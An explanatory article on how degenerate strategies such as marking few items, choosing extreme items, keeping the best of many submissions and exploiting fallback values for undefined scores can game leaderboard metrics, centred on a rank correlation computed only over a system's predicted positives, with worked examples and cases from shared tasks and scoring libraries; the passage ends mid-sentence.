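# How degenerate strategies game leaderboard metrics: the case of a correlation score that ignores negative predictions

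## What a leaderboard score measures and what a degenerate strategy is

A leaderboard is a table that ranks computer systems by a single score. Research on language technology relies heavily on leaderboards, many of which come from shared tasks, competitions in which teams run their systems on the same test data and organisers score and rank the results. Shared tasks date back to the 1980s. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counted 67 of them at three large conferences on natural language processing (NLP) in 2020 alone.

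A leaderboard ranks systems by a scoring formula, and some formulas give a high score to a system that doesn't do the task, such as one that gives every item the same answer. A degenerate strategy is a way of producing predictions that scores well without doing the task. Rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings of the same items agree, has this weakness when it is computed only over the items that a system has marked as having some property.

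### How a shared task runs

The organisers collect items, such as tweets or restaurant reviews, and ask people to annotate them. They then use a rule to turn the annotators' judgements into gold labels, the reference answers against which they score predictions. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, had people label short texts in more than 30 languages for emotions such as joy and fear. They counted an emotion as present when at least two annotators had picked it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was above 0.5.

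Teams receive some of the labelled items to build their systems, but the organisers withhold the gold labels for the test items. Muhammad and colleagues ran their task, part of the long-running SemEval series, on the web platform Codabench in two phases. During development, the leaderboard was open and each participant could submit up to 999 times. During evaluation, the leaderboard was closed and each participant had three submissions, of which the last counted. A submission is a file of predictions. A scoring script matches each prediction with its gold label and computes a single number, which is used to rank the systems. Muhammad and colleagues also gave participants the script.

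Other organisers use stricter rules. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a multiple-choice contest on finance that ranks only complete files of 200 valid answers. In *HalluScoring 2026* (2026), a contest on detecting false output from language models, the organisers never released the test items. Teams sent in their code, and the organisers ran it on the hidden data.

Hidden gold labels stop a team from copying the answers, but they do little to prevent a degenerate strategy. A team can exploit a weakness in the scoring formula without seeing the labels, and participants usually know the formula.

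### Scoring yes-or-no answers

In many tasks, the system decides whether each item has some property. The items it marks as having the property are predicted positives, whether or not the system is right, and the rest are predicted negatives. A confusion table counts the items for each combination of prediction and gold label.

An early example comes from weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued regular forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

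| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The 28 are true positives and the 72 false positives (false alarms). The 23 missed tornadoes are false negatives, and the 2,680 are true negatives. Four common scores come straight from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right, (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.
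- Precision is the share of predicted positives that were right, 28 / 100 = 0.28.
- Recall is the share of real positives that the forecaster caught, 28 / 51 = 0.55.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{\text{predicted positives} + \text{gold positives}} = \frac{56}{151} = 0.37$$

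It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. A forecaster who says "tornado" every time has a recall of 1 but a precision below 0.02. A forecaster who makes a single safe tornado forecast all season, and gets it right, has a precision of 1 but a recall of about 0.02. F1 combines precision and recall so that neither strategy scores well, and both forecasters get roughly 0.04.

Reducing a confusion table to one number loses information, and Opitz (2024) concludes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that a perfect metric can't exist. Opitz also found that organisers of recent shared tasks often gave no convincing argument for their choice of metric. One property Opitz uses to compare metrics is monotonicity, which means that a correct prediction never lowers a system's score and a wrong one never raises it. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes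 in proportion to their size, doesn't have this property.

### Scoring grades

In other tasks, the system predicts a grade, such as how funny a joke is or how angry a message sounds. The gold label is then usually an average of several people's ratings. One way to score the predictions is by their distance from the gold grades, usually measured as the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error). Another is correlation, which measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the gold grades.

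The most common version is Pearson's. With $x_i$ for the system's grade on item $i$, $y_i$ for the gold grade, and a bar for the average over all items, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. For example, if four jokes have gold grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a system predicts 1.2, 1.1, 2.0 and 4.5, the numerator is 5.4, the denominator is about 6.14, and r is about 0.88. Adding ten to every prediction would not change r, because the formula uses only deviations from the average.

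Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho), is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of grades. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. The system above has the first two jokes the wrong way round and the other two in place, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's τ (tau) works on pairs of items. It is the number of pairs that the two orderings put the same way round, minus the number they put opposite ways round, divided by the number of all pairs. Four jokes make six pairs, of which five agree and one disagrees, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

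If the system instead makes a constant prediction, giving all four jokes a grade of 2.2, the average of the predictions is also 2.2, so every deviation $x_i - \bar{x}$ is zero. Each term in the numerator contains one of those deviations, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, because it multiplies the spread of the gold grades by the spread of the predictions, which is zero. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Correlation measures whether two things vary together, so it can't be computed when one of them is constant. The documentation of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, also describes this case as 0/0, and SciPy, a scientific library for Python, raises a warning and returns "not a number" (NaN).

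Rank correlations have the same problem, though some versions hide it. The four jokes now tie, and if each takes the average rank of 2.5, Pearson's formula on the ranks again gives 0/0. The short Spearman formula, which is not valid with ties, gives 0.5. It gives 0.5 for a constant prediction on any number of items, as long as the gold grades have no ties. Nothman's ranking function in *Source code for nltk.metrics.spearman*, part of a Python toolkit for language processing, gives all tied items the rank of the first, and the short formula then gives −0.4. Kendall's τ as defined above gives 0, while the version that corrects for ties gives 0/0. None of these results contains any information about the system. If a script must print a score even when the score is undefined, its author has to choose a number to print instead, called a fallback value.

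### Tasks in two parts

Some tasks ask systems both to find the positives and to grade how strong each one is. In HAHA 2019, a contest on humour in Spanish tweets, systems decided whether a tweet was humorous and, if so, predicted its average rating from one to five stars. The contest ranked systems by F1 on the first part and by root mean squared error on the second, according to *Applying a Pre-trained Language Model to Spanish Twitter Humor Prediction* (2019). An English-language task two years later had a similar structure. Of its 10,000 texts, 6,179 counted as humorous, and *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021) reports a mean humour rating of 2.24 out of 5 for those texts.

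The two parts match the way people annotate. Muhammad and colleagues' annotators first selected the emotions they saw in a text, then rated those emotions. In *SemEval-2026 Task 3*, Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark what a reviewer was judging and the words that expressed the judgement, then had five people rate how positive and how excited each judgement was. They found the standard F1 insufficient for assessing both parts together, so they built a combined score.

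An organiser who scores the grades separately has to decide which items to include, and there are at least three options.

The first is to include every item and treat "no" as a grade of zero. Muhammad and colleagues did this in their intensity track, where systems predicted a level from 0 (no emotion) to 3 and were ranked by Pearson correlation. But when most items are zeros, a system can get much of its correlation by telling zeros from everything else, so the score for grading intensity largely repeats the score for detecting emotion.

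The organiser can instead include only the gold positives, which are the same for every team and all have a human grade. But a system that called one of them negative may not have graded it, so the organiser has to invent a grade or leave it missing.

The third option, to include only the predicted positives, lets the system being tested decide which items it is tested on. It still looks quite reasonable, because the system has graded all of those items. The system has also already lost marks for its misses in the first part, and there is a case for not penalising it twice. An organiser can also end up with something similar because of the software they use. Nothman's correlation function, for example, compares only the items present in both rankings and silently skips the rest.

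### Degenerate strategies

The textbook example of a degenerate strategy is to always answer "no" on a test scored by accuracy. If 1% of the items are positive, this strategy is 99% accurate but finds none of the positives.

Finley's tornado forecasts are a real example. Two months after they appeared in print, the critic G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, against Finley's 96.6%. He also noted, as Murphy recounts, that this would have taken no study of the weather record. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would have ranked a forecaster who never warned anybody above Finley, who caught 28 of 51 tornadoes. Accuracy is monotone in Opitz's sense, so monotonicity alone doesn't stop a degenerate strategy from scoring well. Within months, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score, the share of tornadoes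 caught minus the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm. Finley gets 0.52, and "always no" gets exactly zero. F1 also gives "always no" a zero if it is computed from the counts, although precision on its own is 0/0 because there are no predicted positives.

Organisers can deliberately enter a degenerate strategy as a trivial baseline, to show what score a system can get without doing anything useful. Muhammad and colleagues ran one that always predicts the majority class, and scored it with macro F1, an average of the F1 scores of the separate classes. In Oromo it got 0.232, while a language model they had trained on the task's own data got 0.126. In Yoruba the scores were 0.165 and 0.092. The best teams got 0.616 in Oromo and 0.461 in Yoruba, so the metric did separate good systems from the trivial baseline in these languages. Without that baseline, readers could not have known that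 the trained model did worse than a fixed answer.

None of this requires bad faith. Finley wasn't trying to exploit accuracy, and he scored worse on it because he tried to forecast. Parra Escartín and colleagues list "gaming the system" among the risks of shared tasks, but their example is milder than that phrase suggests. Researchers in machine translation tune their systems to BLEU, an automatic score, though many of them know it is a misleading guide to quality. Teams can also exploit a metric without knowing it. Most classifiers have a threshold, a level of confidence above which they mark an item as positive, and teams commonly set it by trying several values and keeping whichever scores best on the development data. If the metric rewards marking fewer items, this procedure will select a threshold that marks few.

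## How a correlation over predicted positives rewards marking fewer items

Suppose a contest asks systems to find abusive messages and to grade how severe each one is. The organisers score the grading separately, with a rank correlation over predicted positives. Their scoring script takes four steps:

1. Keep the messages that the system marked as abusive and discard the rest.
2. Rank the kept messages by the system's own grades.
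3. Rank the same messages by their gold grades.
4. Compute Spearman's ρ between the two rankings.

With $P$ for the set of messages the system marked, $s_i$ for its grade on message $i$ and $g_i$ for the gold grade, the score is

$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\{s_i\}_{i \in P},\ \{g_i\}_{i \in P}\big)$$

Only messages in $P$ affect the result, so the system is not penalized for missing a positive or rewarded for correctly leaving a harmless message unmarked. A false alarm stays in the calculation, with a gold grade of zero, but it does little harm unless the system grades it above a message that really is abusive. The system's own decisions determine $P$, and therefore which messages it is scored on.

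Any score computed only over a system's own output ignores the items the system missed. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted robot that detects objects in its surroundings, includes a check on whether the detector's confidence matches its accuracy. *Zephyron* notes that this check "cannot account for unreported objects and cannot replace recall", and therefore uses it alongside recall and F1.

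An organiser can avoid the problem by making every system rank every item. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents rank experiments by their expected results, also uses Spearman's ρ. However, a valid submission has to place every experiment in every group exactly once. A missing or unreadable file scores −1, while a random ranking scores 0 on average, so an agent does better by guessing than by leaving experiments out.

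### Three systems and ten messages

The following example is constructed. Ten messages have gold severities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so four are harmless and six are abusive. Three systems mark and grade them, with rank 1 for the mildest message marked:

| Gold severity | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A's rank | unmarked | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
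| System B's rank | unmarked | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| System C's rank | unmarked | – | – | – | – | – | – |

System A finds all six abusive messages and raises no false alarms. Its only mistakes are in the grading, where it swaps three pairs of neighbours. Each of the six ranks is off by one, so the squared differences sum to 6 and

$$\rho_A = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} = 1 - \frac{36}{210} = 0.83$$

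System B marks only the mildest abusive message and the worst one, and puts them in the right order. Its squared differences sum to zero, so ρ is exactly 1. System C marks nothing, so there are no grades to correlate and ρ is undefined. Its score then depends on the fallback value in the script.

B therefore beats A on this score. The order reverses on detection, where F1 is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. B missed four of the six abusive messages, including one of severity 5, but the correlation score did not penalize it for these misses.

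A could also catch up with B without improving its grading at all. Suppose A keeps its grades but unmarks some of the messages it had correctly found. The table covers every way of doing this:

| Messages A still marks | Ways to choose them | Average ρ | Choices that give ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.83 | none |
| 5 | 6 | 0.80 | none |
| 4 | 15 | 0.76 | none |
| 3 | 20 | 0.70 | 8 (40%) |
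| 2 | 15 | 0.60 | 12 (80%) |

A gets a perfect score with three messages if it keeps one from each swapped pair, since the swaps then no longer count. But if a team drops messages at random and must keep the result, its average score falls as it marks fewer messages. Marking fewer items helps when the team can pick the highest-scoring of several attempts, or when it knows which items its system orders well.

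### How luck grows as the test set shrinks

Two marked items can be ranked in only two orders, so without ties ρ is always +1 or −1, and a random order gets a perfect score half the time. With $n$ marked items there are $n!$ possible orders (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$), so a random order is perfect with probability $1/n!$.

For random orderings ρ averages zero, and its standard deviation, the usual size of its swings around zero, is

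$$\text{SD}(\rho) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With 101 marked items that is 0.1, and a random ordering rarely gets far above 0.2. With five it is 0.5. If a team sends in $k$ independent random orderings, the chance that at least one is perfect is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n!}\right)^{k}$$

The last column below takes $k$ = 10.

| Marked items | Possible orders | Standard deviation of ρ | Chance that one random order is perfect | Chance of at least one perfect order in ten |
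|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.71 | 17% | 84% |
| 4 | 24 | 0.58 | 4.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.45 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

The five-item row has a counterpart in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software. Its appendix compares five systems' results on the benchmark and on a private set of working data, and gives the probability of two rankings of five agreeing perfectly by chance as 1 in 120. Perfect agreement is therefore decent evidence with five systems, though it would be almost none with two or three.

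Ranking B above A is a mistake, because A's 0.83 is fairly good evidence that A can grade severity, while B's 1.00 is almost no evidence that B can. A random ordering of six messages does at least as well as A in 21 of 720 cases, or 2.9% of the time. A random ordering of two messages does as well as B half the time.

*Science Prediction Universe* addresses the problem of small tasks by setting a chance level for each task that agents have to beat. This level is the 95th percentile of the scores of 4,000 random valid submissions. For a correlation over two or three marked items, it would be 1.00, because random orders reach 1.00 more than 5% of the time, and no system could beat it. But a score over predicted positives would need a separate chance level for each number of marked items, so systems that marked different numbers of items would face different levels on the same leaderboard.

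### Keeping the best of many submissions

Leaderboards often show each team's best submission, which scores higher, on average, than a typical one. The gap grows with the variation between attempts, so this practice is a bigger problem for a score over predicted positives, where a team can increase the variation by marking fewer items, than for one over a fixed test set. The best of ten random orderings averages about one and a half standard deviations above zero, which is a correlation of 0.15 with 101 marked items and about 0.5 with ten. With two marked items, the average is almost 1.

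If the leaderboard also shows teams their scores during the competition, a team needs little luck to get a perfect score. It marks two messages and submits. If the score is −1, it swaps the two grades and resubmits to get +1.

The effect of keeping only the best result is well documented on other leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chat models by people's votes, where a company could test several variants in private and publish only the highest scorer. In a simulation, this let a family of models that was worse on average overtake a better family that had submitted only once. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama-4 model before one release, and calculates how large a lead must be to survive that much selection.

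The gain from picking the best of several variants depends on how alike they are. If 27 variants make mostly the same mistakes, picking the best gains little, and if they are identical, it gains nothing. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen try, 27 related variants inflate the result about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. This similarity limits the inflation on an ordinary benchmark, where versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. It helps much less when the system picks its own test set, because one submission can mark messages 3 and 8 and the next can mark messages 5 and 9, leaving them with no test items in common. Such attempts are close to the unrelated case, so the figures in the table above are more realistic than they look.

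Yang and Chen also averaged the scores of five versions of one language model on two equally weighted tests, GSM8K, with 1,319 mathematics problems, and MMLU, with 14,042 exam questions. GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the random variation in the average. The organisers of that leaderboard had fixed both test sizes, but when a score covers only predicted positives, a team can make its own test set as small as it likes by marking fewer items positive, which makes the score noisier.

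Shared tasks differ in how much they let teams benefit from repeated submissions. Muhammad and colleagues counted only each participant's last submission, so no one could gain by having the best of several attempts listed. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on finding false statements in computer-written answers about images. It drew 623 submissions from 27 teams, about 23 per team, and the leaderboard lists each team's best system. The organisers resampled the test items 25,000 times to see how stable the ranking was. The top English system had an average rank of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1st to 10th. That interval reflects only chance in which items were in the test, not whatever a team gained by having its best attempt listed.

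### Marking only easy or extreme items

A team that knows where its system is reliable can mark only the items that are easy to order correctly, instead of relying on luck.

*Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) used two large text collections, one of them from Twitter, to estimate whether people associate an action with men or with women, and compared the estimates with human judgements. The highest Spearman correlation, 0.47, came from the 231 phrases (52% of the total) on which the two collections agreed about the direction of the bias. Every method that covered nearly all the phrases scored lower. The agreed phrases were probably the ones with stronger stereotypes, which are easier to estimate. The study reports coverage next to each correlation, so readers can see the trade-off, but they couldn't see it on a leaderboard that listed only the correlation.

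Messages at opposite ends of the scale are easy to order. A system whose grades are typically off by one or two points will often confuse severities 3 and 4 but seldom 1 and 6. If it marks only messages at the ends, its errors are as large as before, but they are small compared with the distance between the two ends.

Statisticians know the general effect from the study of entrance examinations. A correlation depends on how widely the items vary as well as on how closely the two measures agree. Let $r$ be Pearson's correlation over all items, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of the system's grades among the kept items divided by their standard deviation among all items. If the gold grades follow the system's grades along a straight line with even scatter, and the system chooses items by its own grades, the correlation among the kept items is

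$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A narrower range ($u$ below 1) lowers the correlation, and a wider one raises it. Suppose a system has $r$ = 0.6 and its grades follow a bell curve. If it keeps only the half of the items it grades highest, $u$ is 0.60 and the correlation drops to 0.41. If it keeps only the top tenth, the correlation drops to 0.29. If it keeps only the top and bottom fifths, $u$ is 1.48 and the correlation rises to 0.74. The system is equally accurate in all of these cases. Spearman's ρ has no equally simple formula but moves in the same direction.

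This lowering is known as range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, on tests that employers use to choose staff, describes how range restriction makes a test look less valid than it is, and how the effect grows as selection becomes more severe. This happens because researchers can compare test scores with job performance only for the people who were hired. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* separates selection on the test itself, as with Austrian medical schools that admit students solely by an entrance examination, from selection on a related variable. Both have counterparts in two-part tasks. Selection is direct when a system marks everything above a certain grade, and indirect when it uses one model to detect abuse and another to grade it.

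A narrow range of gold grades also makes a correlation unreliable. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compared a wearable sensor with a reference instrument on healthy young adults, whose blood oxygen after exercise varied only between 96% and 99%. With so little variation, the correlation was low, and changing one of the twenty readings by a few points shifted it appreciably.

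Researchers also sometimes raise correlations by selection on purpose. To get more out of a small brain-imaging study, they recruit only people with very high or very low scores on some trait. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* recommends this and acknowledges that it inflates the correlation, but only where there is a real one. If the true correlation is zero, the measured correlation is still zero on average. Similarly, marking the extremes on a leaderboard amplifies the correlation that a system's skill produces, but a system with no skill still needs luck to score well.

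The score does not always reward marking fewer items. A team that raises its threshold, so that its system marks only the messages it ranks worst, narrows the range and should expect a *lower* correlation as long as plenty of items remain. A cautious system not designed to game the metric can therefore score lower than one that marks everything. Raising the threshold starts to help when so few items are left that the correlation depends mostly on chance. A team that wants a reliable gain has to mark a few messages from each end of the scale, as B did.

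A false alarm can even raise the score if the harmless message is easy to rank correctly. Suppose A also marks one of the four harmless messages and gives it the lowest grade. There are now seven marked items, but the squared differences still sum to 6, so ρ rises from 0.83 to 1 − 36/336, or 0.89.

Using ranks limits the effect of outliers. Pearson's correlation uses the grades themselves, so a single very large value can dominate it. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat a warning that outliers can inflate it arbitrarily. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), adding one distant point to a noisy set of made-up scores brought Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's τ, which only counts pairs, was 0.82. Spearman's ρ treats an outlier as just one more rank. But ranks don't help when a system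 leaves out the middle items, because the items that would have exposed its mistakes are then missing from the ranking.

### Filtering by gold positives, or by both

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among those it admitted. The examination also has to keep the right people out, and the order among the admitted can't show whether it did. A detector likewise has to reject harmless messages without rejecting abusive ones, and a correlation over predicted positives doesn't measure whether it does.

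Organisers who want to correlate grades on a subset of items can filter in other ways, and each one conceals different errors:

| Items kept | Missed positives | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positives | Concealed | Count, but do little harm if graded low |
| Gold positives | Count, if the script gives them a low grade | Concealed |
| Positive in either (union) | Count | Count, but do little harm if graded low |
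| Positive in both (intersection) | Concealed | Concealed |

All four discard the messages that both the system and the annotators considered harmless.

Filtering by gold positives scores every system on the same six messages, so the scores are comparable and a system can't gain by marking only two. However, the correlation then ignores false alarms. A system that marks all ten messages as abusive, and grades the six real ones as A does, gets the same 0.83 as A despite its four false alarms. This filter therefore needs an accompanying detection score that penalises false alarms, such as F1. If the script skips gold positives that the system left ungraded, the filter becomes the intersection of gold and predicted positives.

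An intersection gives the system the most freedom, and at least one contest has used it. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets a task in which systems disguise a speaker's voice while leaving the words and intonation intact. To check the intonation, the organisers compute Pearson's correlation between the pitch of the original and disguised recordings, using only segments that are voiced in both, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate and produce a pitch. The restriction is sensible because a whispered sound has no pitch, but a system could remove a badly reproduced vowel from the calculation by turning it into a whisper. The script also shifts the two recordings against each other to maximise the correlation, which is itself a small best-of-many selection.

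Tomashenko and colleagues limited the damage by leaving the correlation out of the ranking and only requiring submissions to exceed 0.3 on average to be valid. They chose that threshold by looking at systems that don't try to preserve intonation, such as ones that transcribe the speech and read it out in a synthetic voice. Their own baseline systems scored around 0.7. The contest also ranks systems by how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong, so a system that passed the pitch check by producing whispered speech would probably do badly on that measure.

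The union keeps every item that either the annotators or the system marked positive, so a system can't drop a message by failing to mark it. One of the scores in Vázquez and colleagues' contest applies this idea to types of error. Annotators mark the false passages in an answer and label each one, for instance as a miscount or an invention. For each label that occurs in the gold annotation or the system's output, the script correlates the annotation with the output over the characters of the answer, then averages over those labels. If the annotators marked a miscount and the system called it an invention, both labels go into the average, so the system can't avoid the miscount by never using that label. If it never uses the label, however, one side of the correlation may have no variation, and the organisers then need a fallback value.

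A union also distorts the correlation by pushing it down. It excludes items that both the system and the gold standard grade zero, so any remaining item graded zero by one must have a positive grade from the other. In an extreme case, a system misses one abusive message, raises one false alarm and correctly gives a thousand harmless messages a zero. The union contains only the two errors, which the system and the gold standard rank in opposite orders, so ρ is −1.

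University admissions produce a similar pattern. Students admitted with weak test scores usually had other strengths, so the test seems to predict little among admitted students. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* distinguishes this effect from range restriction, because it can change a correlation even when the admitted students cover the full range of test scores. A filtered correlation can therefore be misleading even when the kept items span the whole scale.

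A union also doesn't score all teams on the same messages, because each system's false alarms add messages to its own set. Deutsch and colleagues point out that in machine translation contests, correlations computed on different subsets of the data are not fairly comparable. Of the four filters, only the filter by gold positives gives every team the same messages, and only if the script does not skip those a system left ungraded.

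## What the score becomes when a system predicts no positives

System C marked none of the ten messages, so its score is a correlation over an empty list. In the short Spearman formula, the sum of squared differences and $n(n^2 - 1)$ are both zero when $n$ = 0, which gives 0/0. They are also both zero when $n$ = 1, so a system that marks a single message has no score either. The leaderboard still needs an entry for C, and what appears there depends on the scoring script. A had 0.83 and B had 1.00:

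| What the script does | C's entry | Order on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | none | B, A |
| Returns NaN | NaN | depends on the sorting routine |
| Returns 0 | 0.00 | B, A, C |
| Returns 1 | 1.00 | B and C tied, then A |
| Returns −1 | −1.00 | B, A, C |
| Skips the undefined item | none | B, A |

Nobody can mistake a crash for a result, but the organisers of a running contest will probably fix it. In May 2022, JoseAGD (2022) reported in *Division by zero when evaluating task 2*, a thread on the contest site CodaLab, that the scoring script had stopped with a division error. The team suspected that its weak system had found no positives for one of the traits in the task. Within two hours an organiser had patched the script, and the same file went through. The organiser did not say what number the script now used in place of the error, and the leaderboard was private, so the team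 could not work it out from its score.

The crash was a little odd because it happened on the line for recall, which normally divides by the number of gold positives, and a team's predictions can't change that number. A column of zero predictions should have caused the error in the precision calculation instead. Perhaps the script swapped the predictions and the gold labels, or the test data had no positives for that trait. A patch that only suppresses the error would fix neither problem.

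Returning 0 puts C below A and B, but 0 is also what a random ordering scores on average, and many random orderings score lower. A system that finds all six abusive messages but grades them slightly worse than chance, with ρ = −0.1, would finish below C, which found none. A team that expects a negative correlation therefore scores higher by marking nothing. This fallback is easy to overlook. Scoring code in *Unknown evaluation metric*, a forum thread from the contest site CrunchDAO, sets every undefined Spearman correlation to 0 in a single line.

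A fallback of −1 removes that incentive, since no correlation can be lower. A fallback of 1 lifts C above A. Skipping leaves C without a score if there is only one test set. If the contest averages over several languages or topics, skipping drops those where C's score is undefined and averages the rest.

### Where a sort puts a NaN

Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, a NaN is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so a sorting routine that relies on such comparisons cannot place it. Suppose a Python script holds the scores of systems A, C and B in that order (0.83, NaN, 1.00) and sorts them with the highest first. Python's built-in sort compares the NaN with each of its neighbours, gets "false" both times, treats the list as already sorted and returns it unchanged. C's NaN therefore leaves A first and B last, even though B has the higher score.

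Other software sorts NaN by a fixed rule, though not always a helpful one. NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, has put NaN values at the end of an ascending sort since version 1.4.0. A programmer who sorts the scores and then reverses them to put the best system on top will therefore find C in first place. The database PostgreSQL treats NaN as greater than every other number, so a descending sort also lists C first. It does this because sorting and indexing need a definite order, according to its documentation, which was quoted in a 2012 reply to Krosing on the developers' mailing list. Krosing had objected that treating two NaNs as equal breaks the arithmetic standard.

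A NaN can also keep later scores off a leaderboard. On the contest site AIcrowd, a participant called Wang_Yu_Li asked the organisers to delete a NaN result because it was blocking newer submissions. They edited the entry, but the next submission also came out as NaN, and they had to fix it again. A likely cause is that the site replaced a team's score only when a new one was higher, and no number compares as higher than NaN.

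### What common libraries return

SciPy returns NaN for a constant prediction, so an organiser who uses it has to choose a fallback or accept the NaN. SciPy's newer function for the same correlation, *spearmanrho*, also returns NaN if too little data remains after it drops missing values.

Nothman's function in NLTK, the Python toolkit for language processing, returns 0.0 without warning whenever the short formula divides by zero. A comment in the code mentions only the case of a single ranked item, but an empty list also causes division by zero, so C gets 0.

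The function treats a constant prediction on two or more items quite differently. Such a prediction scored −0.4 on the four jokes, and it does worse on longer lists. The tied items all get rank 0. If the gold grades have no ties, their ranks run from 0 to $n - 1$, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{2n-1}{n+1} = \frac{2-n}{n+1}$$

The score is 0 with two items, −0.73 with ten, and −0.97 with a hundred. A team that marks a hundred messages and grades them all the same gets almost the worst score possible, while a team that marks nothing gets 0, even though neither has graded any message higher than another.

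scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, lets the user choose through a setting called zero_division. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *f1_score*, the value can be 0, 1 or NaN. The default acts like 0 and adds a warning. With NaN, an option since version 1.3, the function leaves the undefined value out of any average it takes.

The same setting has very different effects on precision and on F1, because they are undefined under different conditions. Precision is undefined for any system that marks nothing. The documentation of scikit-learn's *precision_score* gives 0 with a warning as the default for that case. F1 is undefined only when there are no true positives, no false positives and no false negatives, which means that neither the system nor the annotators found anything. C has six false negatives, so its F1 is an ordinary 0/6:

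| Score | Undefined when | C by default | C with zero_division = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | the system marks nothing | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | the system marks nothing and there are no gold positives | 0 | 0 |

An organiser who sets zero_division to 1 is safe from C when scoring by F1 and gives C full marks when scoring by precision.

The default setting also distorts the score, because it gives a perfect system and a useless one the same F1 on a test set without positives. In scikit-learn's own example, all six items are negative and the system correctly marks none of them as positive, but its F1 is 0. A system that raised six false alarms on the same items would also get 0.

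Scikit-learn's *r2_score* has a more careful rule, in which the fallback value depends on whether the predictions are correct. The function computes R², a measure of how much of the variation in the gold values a system's predictions account for. If the gold values are constant, the formula gives NaN or minus infinity. By default, the function replaces these with 1.0 if every prediction is exactly right and 0.0 otherwise. The documentation calls this convenient for automatic searches over a model's settings, which need an ordinary number to compare at each step.

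### Two constant baselines in Mu-SHROOM

A year before the SHROOM-Visions contest, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues ran Mu-SHROOM, a contest to find hallucinations (false or unsupported passages) in the output of language models (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). It covered 14 languages and drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. The organisers wrote questions that a Wikipedia page could answer, had language models answer them, and asked at least three annotators per answer to highlight the characters that Wikipedia didn't support. The competing systems had to mark the same characters.

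The contest had two scores, both computed for each answer and then averaged. Intersection over union (IoU) takes the characters that the system marked and those that more than half of the annotators marked, and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. The other score is Spearman's ρ between the share of annotators who marked each character and the probability that the system gave it. Unlike the score in the ten-message example, this ρ covers every character in the answer, so a system can't shrink its test set by marking fewer characters. It can still make the correlation undefined by giving all characters the same probability.

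The organisers needed fallback values for answers that contained no hallucination. For these, IoU is 1 if the system also marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. ρ is 1 if the system gives every character the same probability, whatever that probability is, and 0 otherwise. On an answer that contains hallucinations, a constant prediction gets a ρ of 0.

The organisers also entered two trivial baselines. "Mark none" gives every character a probability of 0, and "mark all" gives every character a probability of 1. If $m$ of the $N$ answers in a language are free of hallucinations, either baseline gets 1 on those and 0 on the rest:

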